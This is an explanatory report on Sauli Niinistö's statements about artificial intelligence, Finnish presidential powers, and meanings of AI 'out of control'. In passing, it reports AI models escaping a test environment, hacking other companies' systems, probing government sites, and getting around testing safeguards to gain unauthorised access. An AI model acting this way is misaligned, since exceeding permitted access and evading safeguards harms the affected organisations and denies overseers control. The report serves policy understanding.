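# Sauli Niinistö on artificial intelligence, human control and security

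## What does it mean for AI to escape human control, and why would a Finnish president speak of it?

Sauli Niinistö, born in 1948, was President of Finland from 1 March 2012 to 1 March 2024. He had earlier led the centre-right National Coalition Party, served as finance minister from 1996 to 2003 and been Speaker of Parliament. Finns elected him to two six-year terms, the most a president may serve in a row under section 54 of the *Constitution of Finland* (1999, Ministry of Justice translation). Russia, NATO and national defence took up much of his presidency. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Finland, which had stayed outside military alliances during and after the Cold War, joined NATO on 4 April 2023. ERR News' *Sauli Niinistö references Russia, Ukraine and NATO in final press conference*, a short report on his last press conference as president,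 covers Russian talk of nuclear weapons, European support for Ukraine and Sweden's entry into NATO, but not artificial intelligence (AI).

Niinistö did speak about AI on other occasions. Whether he warned that it could escape human control depends partly on which of the phrase's several meanings is used. How much a Finnish president's words can achieve depends on the subject, because the office has strong powers in some fields and almost none in others.

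### What the president can decide

Finland divides executive power between the President and the Government, the cabinet that the Prime Minister leads and that needs the confidence of Parliament. The President has the most influence in foreign policy, which section 93 of the Constitution says the President directs in cooperation with the Government. According to the official description of the office by the President of the Republic of Finland, the Government prepares matters and the President then decides on them together with the Government. These decisions cover Finland's foreign policy initiatives, instructions to its representatives abroad in matters of principle, the delegations it sends to international negotiations, and the signing and ratification of treaties. Parliament must approve any treaty that contains legislative provisions or has great significance, and the President needs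 its authorisation to decide on war and peace.

The President is also Supreme Commander of the armed forces, and in that role appoints the officers and decides on the basic guidelines of military defence, significant changes in military preparedness and the principles by which the Defence Forces carry out their task. The Commander of the Defence Forces makes a recommendation, and the Minister of Defence must be present. If the Defence Forces wanted weapons that choose their own targets, the question could well reach the President as a military matter "of substantial importance in principle".

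Rules for the companies that build and sell AI go through Parliament instead. The Government or a member of Parliament can introduce a bill, but the President cannot. Once Parliament has passed it, the President has three months to approve it. The President can delay the bill by refusing, which sends it back to Parliament. If Parliament then passes it again without changing its substance, it becomes law without the President's approval.

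Much of Finland's law on AI comes from the European Union. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state, and developers outside Europe also plan around it. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes the American company's safety practices, refers to models that the Act covers. The Government prepares Finland's position on such legislation, Parliament's Grand Committee examines it, and the Prime Minister represents Finland in the European Council, where EU leaders meet. The President has no regular part in this process. Executive power has shifted towards the Government over the past century, and by the presidency's own official account, EU membership has contributed to this.

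Niinistö could influence civilian AI policy almost only by speaking about it. He could help set the agenda by raising the subject with the whole country at New Year, with members of Parliament when he opened their session, or with foreign leaders, but he could not license a model, order a test or ban a product. If he asked for rules only in general terms, the reason may be the limits of his office as much as any vagueness of his own, since others were responsible for the details.

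### AI as a security question

A president with these powers has most room to act when a subject counts as foreign policy or defence, and Finland defines security broadly. Under its model of comprehensive security, authorities, business, organisations and citizens prepare for threats together. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, Niinistö's successor, Alexander Stubb (2025), traced the model to the Second World War, from which Finns concluded that their society could cope only by acting together. The model, now set out in the Security Strategy for Society, is meant to protect every function of society and all critical infrastructure, including digital networks, against deliberate or unintentional threats. Stubb spoke in February 2025, eleven months after Niinistö left office, but the model is far older than either presidency.

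Stubb did not mention AI in that speech. He said that other governments, in both the West and the East, no longer separate technology, economic policy and security from their political aims, and he concluded that Finland has to use its own tools in an equally integrated way. This argument extends easily to AI, which politicians often call a "disruptive technology", meaning a new technology that they expect to change economies or the balance of power quickly.

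Regulators, economic ministries and AI companies deal with AI when it is treated as a matter of consumer protection or industrial policy. Treating it as a security question also involves the President, the Defence Forces and the intelligence services. Comprehensive security extends this to ordinary citizens and the companies that run power grids and data networks.

People also come to expect more of the state. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms makers in an interview with the news agency NTB, published in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). He argued that the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they produced. He was speaking a week after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of development.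 The comparison is persuasive about urgency but less useful for working out how to intervene, because governments already license arms makers and are their main customers, and they have no such leverage over a software company in another country.

Preparedness is the most familiar of these tools. A hospital or an electricity company plans how to keep operating if a system it relies on fails or an intruder takes it over. In a grave crisis, the President has emergency powers under the Preparedness Act and the State of Defence Act. Section 23 of the Constitution also permits temporary exceptions to fundamental rights during an armed attack, or during other emergencies that are specified in law and seriously threaten the nation. Even a dramatic AI failure would justify such exceptions only if it met one of those legal definitions.

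Intelligence gathering is another. Since a 2018 amendment, section 10 has allowed Parliament to limit the secrecy of private communications by law to collect intelligence on military activities, or on other activities that seriously threaten national security. The wording is not limited to foreign states or weapons, so it could in principle cover a sufficiently dangerous AI project.

Arms control is closest to the President's own powers. States negotiate treaties to limit weapons, and the President decides who represents Finland at the talks and whether Finland signs. Parliament would still have to approve any major treaty, normally by a simple majority. A treaty that gave an international body powers significant for Finland's sovereignty would need two thirds of the votes cast.

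A drawback of thinking of AI in this way is that it directs attention to adversaries. Stubb spoke of hostile actors who may turn the openness of Finnish society against it, and of the *Eagle S*, a vessel that the Finnish authorities seized after events in the Baltic Sea. He counted attribution, the naming of whoever is behind an attack, as a form of response. But an AI system that escapes its own developers' control may have no hostile state behind it, which would leave nobody to name. When a head of state calls AI a security threat, he may well mean AI used by an enemy, so the remark alone is not a warning about AI that nobody controls.

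### Four meanings of "out of control"

The phrase can express at least four worries, which differ in what has escaped and from whose control. A remedy for one may not help with another.

When AI safety researchers talk about AI escaping human control, they usually mean a system that acts against its operators. The full form is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system. The worry comes from how developers build frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. They train a model on large amounts of data and reward it for good results, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so it can learn ways of getting those results that nobody intended. If the model also works as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own through other software, it can act on those unintended methods in the world. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after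 a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published that November.

This was OpenAI's second pause in three months, the Associated Press reported in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The earlier pause followed a July incident in which, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and of four other services. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company decided in October to stop giving frontier models internet access during training. These events were not a loss of control in the full sense, because the people in charge could still halt the training,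 and did. Niinistö cannot have had them in mind in his farewell speech of 1 March 2024, because they happened more than two years later.

A weapon can be out of human control while working exactly as its makers intended. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A crew might launch a drone over a front line and leave it to strike whatever its software classes as a tank. People have still chosen where to send it and what it should look for, but they no longer decide on the particular target at the moment of attack. One objection is that the software will sometimes mistake a bus for a tank. Another, which better software would not remove, is that nobody is clearly responsible for a death that no person chose. States can regulate such weapons by treaty, and armies can set their own rules, such as requiring a person to confirm each attack. In Finland the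 President, as Supreme Commander, would have a direct say.

Misuse occurs when people direct an AI system towards a harmful end, as when a foreign intelligence service has a language model write thousands of false news stories for Finnish readers before an election. The system does what its operators tell it to, so greater obedience, which would fix a system that defies its operators, could make misuse worse. Developers therefore treat the two problems separately, and OpenAI lists misuse alongside misalignment, the field's word for a system whose aims depart from those its developers intended. Misuse fits comprehensive security better than the other worries do, since there is usually an adversary to detect, name and prepare for.

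People also say that AI is getting out of control when they mean its development as a whole. Even if every system obeys its user and every user means well, new models arrive faster than parliaments can pass laws or officials can learn to test them. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a Finnish-Norwegian appeal signed by leaders, cites a warning from scientists and executives that development could outpace the ability to manage emerging risks. Political control has weakened in this case, and the remedies are also political: quicker law-making, more expertise inside government, or slower development. A speaker can hold this view without believing that any machine will resist a human command.

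The worries are linked. Hurried development leaves less time for testing, and a poorly tested model is more likely to surprise the engineers or soldiers who run it. But in a political speech, a phrase such as "humans must stay in charge" may refer to any of these worries, and only the surrounding sentences show which one the speaker meant. A demand that a person approve every strike concerns weapons, and a complaint that legislation lags behind concerns pace. Neither is a prediction that AI will escape its makers. Readers therefore need to check which of these four meanings apply to each of Niinistö's statements on AI.

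## What did he tell Finns about AI in his New Year's speeches and in Parliament?

Niinistö gave Finns few statements on AI to which those four meanings could apply. As president he made twelve New Year's speeches, opened Parliament twelve times, closed it at the end of three electoral periods and gave a farewell speech there on 1 March 2024, his last day in office. In these 28 speeches he mentioned AI three times, never for more than two sentences, and did not say that it might escape human control. He came closest in the farewell speech, where he moved within a few paragraphs from AI replacing humans to unmanned weapons, and then to what controls advanced systems.

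### The New Year's speeches

Niinistö first discussed technology in his New Year's speeches as a matter of jobs. In 2014 he said a "technological revolution" was ending many traditional professions and had brought layoffs to Finnish industry, but was also creating new kinds of work. In 2015 he listed technology and automation among the changes facing Finland as its economic foundation eroded. In 2018 he said technological advances were quickly creating new industries and that Finland had the know-how to lead. His speeches of 2013, 2016 and 2017 have no passage on technology.

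By New Year 2020 he was connecting technology with power. Discussing competition between the United States, China and Russia, he said that Europe was already a superpower in trade, economics, science and technology, and that these fields might shape the geopolitics of the future. He still did not mention AI.

He named it for the first and only time at New Year a year later. Niinistö (2021), in *President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö's New Year's Speech*, told a country tired of the coronavirus pandemic that the world before 2020 would not come back. The virus was only one reason. The climate was warming faster than people had feared, relations between the powers were in turmoil, and sums in the trillions had become common in monetary economics. New technologies "ranging from artificial intelligence to quantum computing" were also making a rapid breakthrough. (Quantum computers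 use the physics of very small particles to attack certain problems that ordinary computers handle badly.)

Niinistö urged Finns to adapt to all the changes he had listed, including AI. He said that a new situation offers a chance to do things better, and that although a new world may feel frightening, clinging to an old one that will not return would be much more dangerous.

Niinistö did not raise AI in his New Year's speeches of 2022 or 2023, the second of which came ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By his last New Year's speech, on 1 January 2024, ChatGPT had been in public use for more than a year. In *New Year's Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, Niinistö (2024) named climate change and the division between China and the United States as two "fateful questions" for the world. He mentioned "disruptive technologies" only later, between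 geopolitics and climate change in a list of forces that were making the world totally different. He used the list to introduce his view that children would still need reading, mathematics and physical education, however modern the teaching became.

| New Year | What he said about technology | Did he name AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No passage on technology | No |
| 2014 | A "technological revolution" ends some jobs and creates others | No |
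| 2015 | Technology and automation are changing; human factors are not | No |
| 2016 | No passage on technology | No |
| 2017 | No passage on technology | No |
| 2018 | Advances create new industries and change work | No |
| 2019 | No passage on technology, apart from nuclear weapons | No |
| 2020 | A European strength that may shape geopolitics | No |
| 2021 | AI and quantum computing are breaking through; cyber attacks threaten society | Yes |
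| 2022 | Nothing about AI | No |
| 2023 | Nothing about AI | No |
| 2024 | "Disruptive technologies" are among the forces changing the world | No |

### How he spoke about threats he wanted dealt with

Niinistö found room for detail in his New Year's speeches when a danger worried him, though a short mention does not prove that he thought a subject minor, since these speeches cover many subjects. In his 2019 speech, he said the danger foremost in his mind was the return of nuclear weapons to everyday international politics. He said that if the Cold War arms control treaties collapsed, new ones would have to replace them, and that Finland was ready to help build contacts for the negotiations. He also admitted that Finland could do little alone, and said that Europe had to get back to the tables where others were deciding its future.

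Niinistö returned to arms control when he opened Parliament in February 2020. He reviewed the state of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and New START, which limits American and Russian nuclear weapons. He also recommended supporting partners' efforts to bring "new weapons systems" under common limits and control. The phrase could include autonomous weapons, but it comes at the end of a passage on nuclear arms, so he more probably meant new kinds of nuclear weapons. In February 2021, two days before New START was due to expire, he welcomed the news that the United States and Russia would extend it by five years, and he repeated Finland's offer to support further talks.

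In his 2021 New Year's speech, Niinistö said that "data breach" was too weak a term for what had happened to Parliament and to citizens' health data. He called such cyber attacks an assault on the entire social order as well as on individuals, and said that Finland must become better at foiling them, including at the international level. Earlier in the speech, he had mentioned AI in part of one sentence, without saying who was harmed, who was responsible or what should be done.

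He had been asking for action on cyber security since early in his presidency. In *Speech by President of the Republic Sauli Niinistö at the opening of Parliament*, Niinistö (2014) called it a new dimension of security. He said that the country's key functions increasingly depended on data networks and that an opponent could use cyber operations alone or with other kinds of pressure or force. He asked for new legislation that would respect fundamental rights and privacy, and suggested that Parliament follow the matter closely.

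Niinistö told Parliament that the country needed a cyber security law even though civilian legislation was outside his powers, so those limits are a less convincing explanation for how little he said about AI. A more likely explanation is that cyber attacks already had known targets and a place in defence planning, while few politicians in 2019 or 2021 could have said what an AI security law should contain. He may instead have thought AI less urgent, but the speeches do not show which explanation is right.

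### AI on a list of security topics

Niinistö came closest to calling AI a security matter on 25 April 2019, when he opened a newly elected Parliament. It was also the first time he mentioned AI in any of these speeches. Finland was about to take over the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, with security as one of its priorities. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, Niinistö (2019) listed topics ranging from terrorism and arms control to migration and climate change, including "everything related to cyber and hybrid threats and artificial intelligence". He said nobody could manage any of these without close cooperation.

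He grouped AI with cyber and hybrid threats in a single item on a list. Hybrid threats are hostile acts that stop short of open war, such as sabotage or organised disinformation. Fifteen days earlier, in his speech closing the previous Parliament, he had said that malicious networks and individuals had new means of harming others, and had praised new laws on civil and military intelligence. Together, the two speeches suggest that he was thinking of adversaries misusing AI, but he did not explain why AI was on the list.

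In February 2020 Niinistö told Parliament that at least four threats to the common future came readily to mind: nuclear weapons, terrorism, pandemics and climate change. He did not list AI. In February 2021, a month after he had mentioned AI at New Year, he opened Parliament without mentioning it. In 2022 he spoke about hybrid threats and called for faster work on Finland's emergency legislation, again without mentioning AI.

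Niinistö (2023), in *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö*, came a little closer to discussing AI when he opened a new Parliament on 13 April. He asked whether Finland could detect and prevent increasingly advanced cyber attacks "and other threats enabled by new technologies". He said that answering such threats would take national legislation, international regulation, and cooperation through the EU, other institutions and new coalitions. "New technologies" could well include AI, but also much else, and he proposed the same remedies for security threats in general, including terrorism. He also said that rapidly developing military technology might affect how countries apply existing agreements. He had just been discussing the status of the Åland Islands, which treaties keep demilitarised, so he was probably not referring to AI weapons in particular.

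His remaining speeches at the opening of Parliament add little about AI. In 2013 he talked about energy and environmental technology, and in 2015 and 2016 he did not discuss technology at all. In 2018 he told members that they could not stop global change and had to work out how the country could keep up with it. His examples were working life, climate change, an ageing population, immigration and the emptying of remote areas, rather than AI. When he opened Parliament for the last time, on 7 February 2024, he spoke about defence, the economy and the eastern border. Three weeks later, he mentioned AI near the start of his farewell speech.

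In these speeches Niinistö spoke of losing control over other things, but not over AI. At New Year 2013 he said that control of the economy was no longer solely in Finns' own hands. In February 2016 he described migration into Europe as uncontrolled, and in his closing speech of 29 March 2023 he said that no one would win if climate change and biodiversity loss got "out of control".

### The farewell speech of 1 March 2024

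Niinistö gave his farewell speech in Parliament as he handed the presidency to Alexander Stubb. In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Sauli Niinistö in Parliament* (Niinistö, 2024), he began with the paradox "Everything has changed and nothing has changed," then defended each half.

Niinistö said the mood had changed. War, peace and security were on people's minds, climate change cast a shadow over everyone's life, and people who had once expected things to improve now often hoped only to avoid the worst. Technology had changed too, seemingly at an accelerating pace. After automation and robots, he said, "we are living the eve of the breakthrough of artificial intelligence". People could only speculate how far AI would take them and how much it would replace them. Technology was meant to make life easier, but while physical exertion might have decreased, mental pressures had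 grown.

He then discussed what he called the technology of destruction. He said drones and unmanned weapons, which he described as "insidious operators", were starting to appear. He contrasted them with environmental technology, which he said gave some hope of repairing part of the damage industry had caused.

In Niinistö's view, humankind had neither developed a new inner attitude nor given up an old one since the Hellenistic period, roughly the last three centuries BC. Greek writers of that time had already described all the emotions he listed in opposing pairs: love and hate, jealousy and compassion, greed for power and submission, belligerence and the desire for peace.

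He then connected what stays the same in people with what has changed, saying that the old feelings and emotions "control increasingly advanced systems and equipment". He did not spell out the implication, but it is fairly clear. People driven by jealousy or greed for power can do far more damage with far stronger tools. People also use those tools out of compassion and a desire for peace, so the argument gives grounds for concern without predicting disaster.

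As examples, Niinistö said that everyone followed what Presidents Biden, Putin and Xi said and how Donald Trump was trying to return to power, and that their statements affected the lives of eight billion people. He added that anyone who has talked with these leaders in confidence realises that their innermost feelings guide them and affect their decisions, as with everybody else. He concluded that diplomacy is "also a solo sport", in which individuals matter as well as institutions.

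Most of what followed was about foreign policy, NATO and Finland's defence. Towards the end he came back to the paradox. He said everything would keep changing, perhaps faster than before, and Finland would need to adapt quickly, but the human mind would remain the same and diplomacy would still require discretion. He gave the example of the investigation into the breaking of the Balticconnector gas pipeline, which he said had gone well because everyone involved worked quietly and with determination. He did not ask for any law, treaty or technical safeguard on AI or unmanned weapons.

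### Earlier versions of the same thought

Niinistö had been working on this idea for at least nine years. In his 2015 New Year's speech, he said that technology, automation, production methods and working practices were all changing, "yet human factors remain the same". He meant this reassuringly: Finns were still reliable, loyal and responsible professionals, and the country's wellbeing would still depend on their attitudes.

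Two years later his message was less comfortable. Speaking at Finlandia Hall in Helsinki, he said that robots were taking people into new realms while basic human mentality stayed the same, according to Finland Today, an English-language news site. The official text, *Speech by President of the Republic Sauli Niinistö at the opening of Parliament* (Niinistö, 2017), dates the speech to 2 February 2017. He told the members that technology, the digital world and robots had changed everyday life, "at least externally", but that negative and positive feelings persisted within and between nations, and so "the same issues always arise". He then turned to the economy without saying, as he did in 2024, that these feelings control the machines.

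He also expressed this idea without referring to machines. He closed his 2018 New Year's speech by saying that the world changes but something remains the same, and quoted a character in Aleksis Kivi's novel *Seven Brothers* on how people can choose between harmony and trouble. In February 2020, after attending Holocaust commemorations in Poland and Israel, he told Parliament that human nature had not become immune to hate over a few generations. He warned that an ordinary person could become cruel, first in words and then in deeds. When he spoke in 2024 of emotions that had lasted for centuries, he was connecting AI to a view of human nature he already held.

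### A warning about machines or about people?

A listener could reasonably have heard Niinistö's farewell speech as a warning about loss of control. In a passage about change that seemed to keep speeding up, he said people could only speculate how far AI would take them. He also raised the prospect that it would replace humans, and a person whom a machine has replaced is no longer there to correct it. He then turned to uncrewed weapons and called the weapons themselves operators, as though they acted on their own.

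The wording is weaker evidence than it first appears. Niinistö made the remark about replacing humans after mentioning automation and robots and before turning to physical exertion and mental pressure, which suggests that he was thinking about work, as he had been in 2014 and 2018. Unmanned weapons are also not necessarily autonomous, since a soldier several kilometres away may be flying the drone and choosing each target. Niinistö did not say that the weapons select targets without a human.

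He concluded that human emotions control advanced systems, which is true only if people remain in charge of them. If people lost control of an AI system, its owners' emotions would no longer govern what it did. He worried about who those people are and what motivates them, which is why he used four politicians as examples and proposed diplomacy as the answer.

Niinistö's farewell is better read as a warning about people in control of powerful technology, with AI as his newest example. It could be connected to the worry about losing control of AI, since leaders who are jealous of a rival or greedy for power might rush an AI system into use before anyone knows how to control it. That extension is reasonable, and a supporter could argue that he left his listeners to make it, but he did not make it himself, and nothing in the earlier versions of the thought suggests that he had it in mind.

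## What did he tell diplomats and the press, and what rules did he ask for?

Outside Parliament and his New Year's speeches, Niinistö mentioned AI in a March 2023 address to American state legislators, saying that partners had to cooperate if such technologies were to develop in line with their values. In October 2024, seven months after leaving office, he advised the European Union to give its AI research more of a defence purpose. Neither proposal would limit what AI developers may build, and he is not known to have warned in an interview that AI could escape human control.

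### Speeches to diplomats

Ambassadors would have been an obvious audience for a president who wanted an international agreement on AI. Niinistö gave three of his speeches to diplomats between May 2023 and March 2024, when ChatGPT was already widely used.

On 11 May 2023, he spoke at the annual dinner for foreign ambassadors in Helsinki. In *Republikens president Sauli Niinistös tal vid middagen för den diplomatiska kåren*, Niinistö (2023) listed the threats facing the world: the war in Ukraine and wars elsewhere, climate change, biodiversity loss, extreme poverty, the rising cost of living, and food and energy crises. He did not mention AI or any other technology. He asked countries to engage with each other, above all with those that see the world differently.

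On 22 August 2023, Niinistö told Finland's heads of mission that it seemed "as if history was being fast forwarded", referring to war and Finland's entry into NATO. He warned of "dirty tricks", said that cyber and hybrid operations had become commonplace, and asked for investment in security to fill gaps in capabilities and legislation. He also said that people outside Finland were sowing discord there, and that the country's first line of defence was between its people's ears. He did not mention AI-written propaganda, though it would have fitted this passage as an example of misuse. He spoke of bringing only climate change under control.

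The third speech was his farewell to the foreign ambassadors on 1 March 2024, the same day he told Parliament that the breakthrough of AI was close. *Address to the Diplomatic Corps by President Sauli Niinistö* (Niinistö, 2024) has one sentence on technology: "Emerging technologies are advancing at a breath-taking speed." The sentence came between one on geopolitical upheaval and one on climate change and biodiversity. Of the four meanings of "out of control", it is closest to development outrunning politics, but he did not say that governments or laws were falling behind. He then discussed Finland's NATO membership and ended by repeating his advice from May 2023 that the world needed more diplomacy, not less.

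He spoke openly about dangers to humanity as a whole. Niinistö (2017), in *Speech by President of the Republic Sauli Niinistö at the Ambassador Seminar*, told Finnish ambassadors that unsustainable development threatened the foundations of human existence, and he named climate change, scarce resources and the loss of biodiversity. His second theme shaping humankind's future was weapons of mass destruction. He also said that the end of the Arctic region would mark the end of the world. He did not list AI among the dangers in 2017, when few heads of state would have, and he still did not include it in his list of May 2023.

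### Arms control and new technology

Niinistö came closer to the question of autonomous weapons on 13 May 2017 at the Lennart Meri Conference, a security conference in Tallinn. He called for a "fresh look at the bigger picture", including technology development, weapons of mass destruction, arms control and military confidence-building (steps that make a surprise attack less likely, such as openness about exercises). He said that most of Europe's arms control measures dated from the Cold War and that the range of measures needed modernising.

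Niinistö did not say which new technologies he had in mind or what the modernised toolbox should contain, though someone who wanted rules for autonomous weapons could have built on his remarks. His two biggest concerns were about older weapons, namely the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the prospects for nuclear disarmament, including in North Korea.

The same goes for a speech he gave to Finland's defence community in November 2018. According to Radio Canada International's *Finland ready to back new nuclear disarmament talks, says president Niinistö* (2018), he said that old destabilising forces were returning and that "new dangerous factors" were rising too. That phrase is broad enough to include AI, but his offer was to tell other leaders that Finland would help start new arms talks, because a world without the Cold War nuclear weapons treaties could slide into what he called an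 "Ice Cold War".

In the speeches and remarks described here, Niinistö made no proposal for AI as specific as the one he made for nuclear missiles. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2019, he discussed the end of the INF Treaty, under which the United States and Russia had given up intermediate-range nuclear missiles. *President Niinistö in Munich* (Office of the President of Finland, 2019) records his suggestion that the two countries could agree on other arrangements to keep such missiles from threatening Europe. He told Finnish reporters that his greatest concern was the dismantling of treaties without any thought of what would replace them.

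Between those two occasions, on 12 December 2018, the Boston Global Forum and the Michael Dukakis Institute named him World Leader for Peace and Cybersecurity at Harvard University's Loeb House. Boston Global Forum's *President of the Republic of Finland, Mr. Sauli Niinistö's speech* (2019) confirms the award but quotes nothing from him about AI. Cyber security had been one of his themes since 2014, so the award doesn't show that he held a position on AI.

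### AI and "our own values"

Niinistö visited the United States with a delegation of Finnish companies from 6 to 10 March 2023, about a month before Finland joined NATO. On the first day he addressed a joint session of the Washington State legislature. Finland and the state had signed a memorandum in 2021 to deepen their economic ties, and he wanted faster cooperation in high technology and green industry.

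Niinistö told the legislators that competitiveness and national security would in future be closely tied to emerging technologies. He named 6G (the next generation of mobile networks), quantum computing and artificial intelligence, and said both sides had a lot to gain from cooperation. He then said they could make sure that these technologies "will be developed and used in line with our own values" only by working together. This was the closest he came to stating a principle for AI in his speeches abroad.

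By "our" he meant Finland and the United States, which he had described at the start of the speech as standing for the same values. The sentence therefore implies that others might develop AI according to different values, and after several minutes on Russia's war, his listeners would probably have thought of Russia. Misuse is the closest of the four meanings, because an AI system that ignored its makers' instructions would be a problem for democracies and autocracies alike, and sharing values with an ally would not by itself make the system easier to stop. The visit was also partly about trade, and the sentence led into his hope that cooperation between Finland and the state would produce results.

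He visited the headquarters of Microsoft and Amazon the same day, and drew on both visits at Stanford University on 7 March. According to the Office of the President of Finland's *President Niinistö in the United States* (2023), he said there that government and business had converging interests in security, and that it was crucial for them to work together as technological competition accelerated. He gave a broader reason during the trip, saying that the main challenges in safety, the environment and climate change were "very technology-intensive", at least in their solutions.

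At the Stanford event, Risto Siilasmaa, who chaired the Finnish government's Technology Advisory Board, said that governments needed smart regulation of new technology and that politicians would have to go back to school to understand it. The Stanford Daily's *President Niinistö of Finland visits Stanford, calls for trans-atlantic security cooperation* (2023) attributes this call for regulation to Siilasmaa alone. In his own argument, Niinistö treated large technology companies as partners in national defence. Another panellist, Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory, gave a reason to do so when he said that companies in Ukraine saw themselves as part of the country's defence and Western ones did not. The argument is sound for cyber defence but less useful for frontier AI models, where the company may itself be the source of the danger and a government may need to inspect it as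 well as work with it.

Seven months later, on 10 October 2023, Niinistö gave a speech on quantum technology as he helped launch a 20-qubit quantum computer in Espoo. He said that technology had long been at the core of foreign and security policy, and that the United States and China were now racing for superiority in a contest that affected everyone. Quantum technology would bring opportunities and threats, he said, and Finland and its partners had to make full use of the opportunities and manage the threats effectively. He did not name AI or say what managing the threats would involve. Most of the speech was about how well placed Finland was to compete, with its own quantum industry and Europe's most powerful supercomputer.

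### Interviews and press conferences

About six web searches in Finnish and English, and one search of news sites, found no interview or press conference, during or after his presidency, in which Niinistö said that AI might escape human control. The searches did not go through the archives of Yle (the public broadcaster), the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat*, the television company MTV or the news agency STT one by one. Niinistö spoke to Finnish reporters often during his twelve years as president, and a general search could easily miss a passing remark in a radio or television interview. Attributing such a warning to him would still require the date, the outlet and his words.

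In the interviews and press conferences found for this report, the technology he worried about was nuclear weapons. He told *The New York Times* in September 2023 that Europe should be careful about escalation in Ukraine, and Ukrainska Pravda used his warning as the headline of *The risk that nuclear weapons could be used is tremendous* (2023). At his last press conference as president, on 29 February 2024, he advised treating Russia's nuclear talk with some suspicion, saying that Russia takes every advantage it can from what it says. But he also called such talk very serious in any context and said that nuclear weapons "would destroy the country", ERR News reported.

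A journalist writing about Russia would probably have cut a sentence on AI, so news reports are weaker evidence than the full texts of his speeches that he didn't mention it. The reports do suggest that in his last year in office he was stressing to reporters the war and the risk that it would spread.

### The 2024 preparedness report

Niinistö gave his most detailed advice on security after he left office. In March 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, asked him to examine how well Europe could cope with crises and war. He was to analyse current risks, anticipate future threats, make preparedness part of all EU policy, and improve cooperation between civilian and military bodies and between public and private ones. This was close to asking him to apply comprehensive security, the Finnish model, to the whole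 Union. *Safer Together* (Niinistö, 2024), the resulting report, has nine chapters.

The report, published on 30 October 2024, contains around 80 recommendations. One deals directly with AI. According to Kyiv Polytechnic Institute's *EU should strengthen dual-use research and innovation, high profile report says*, the EU should build defence and dual-use (both civilian and military) aims into its research on basic technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The stated purpose was to "reduce dependencies" and keep Europe from "lagging further behind the leading powers".

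This is a worry about having too little AI. It differs from the concern that AI makes existing threats worse, for example by helping an attacker find weak points in a hospital's network, and from the concern about loss of control, which could happen without an attacker. A Europe with strong research of its own might be better able to examine foreign models and defend itself against people who misuse them, so the recommendation could indirectly help with oversight. It could also add to the pressure to move quickly, since funding military AI would mean deciding sooner which decisions soldiers should leave to a machine, and trying to catch up with the leading powers would discourage slowing down for testing.

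The recommendation was not binding. The European Commission's *Strengthening Europe's civil and military preparedness and readiness* describes the report as guidance for later initiatives, including a preparedness strategy and a white paper on defence. In other areas, Niinistö proposed changes to how the EU makes decisions. For example, he suggested majority voting in foreign and security policy because existing procedures might keep the Union from responding quickly and together.

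Finnish experts responded to the report, but on preparedness in general rather than on AI. *The Niinistö report on preparedness*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, discussed the limits of what the EU can learn from Finland. Sitra, a Finnish public fund that studies the country's future, objected in *President Niinistö's security report overlooks the following three tensions* that he looked mostly at the present and the medium term, although choices made in a crisis also shape the distant future. Sitra granted that he had considered some slower changes, including dependence on critical technologies.

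The objection has some force, because his brief expressly included future threats. In his defence, the Commission wanted advice for its 2024–2029 term, and there was a war on the EU's border. For AI, the distinction between near and distant threats has held up poorly anyway, because within two years of the report OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' systems.

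### What he proposed, and how binding it was

Niinistö made few proposals about AI, or about new technology broadly enough to include it. Two come from his speeches to Parliament.

| Date | Proposal | Who was to act | Instrument | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | Cooperate closely on security topics, AI among them | Finland and its EU partners | None named | Not stated |
| 6 March 2023 | Develop and use AI in line with "our own values" | Finland, the United States and partners | Cooperation | Voluntary |
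| 7 March 2023 | Work together on security and new technologies | Governments and companies | Cooperation | Voluntary |
| 13 April 2023 | Answer threats "enabled by new technologies" (AI not named) | Finland, the EU, other institutions and new coalitions | National legislation, international regulation | Laws would bind, but he gave no content |
| 10 October 2023 | Manage the threats from quantum technology (AI not named) | Finland and its partners | None named | Not stated |
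| 30 October 2024 | Give EU research on AI defence and dual-use aims | The EU | Research programmes | Advisory |

He asked for legislation and regulation only in April 2023, when he was speaking about new technologies in general. When he named AI, he asked for cooperation or research. None of the six proposals would require a developer to test a model, report an accident or let an outsider inspect its work.

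### The appeal of September 2026

His successor, Alexander Stubb, asked for all three in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he published with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September 2026. Including Stubb and Støre, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it. According to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), its purpose was to keep the most advanced AI models under humanity's control. Stubb said that people should be in the driver's seat, and Støre said that development should go no faster than people's ability to stay in charge of it.

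The leaders had loss of control in mind as well as pace. Capable AI systems, they wrote, had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published makes demands of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
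- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

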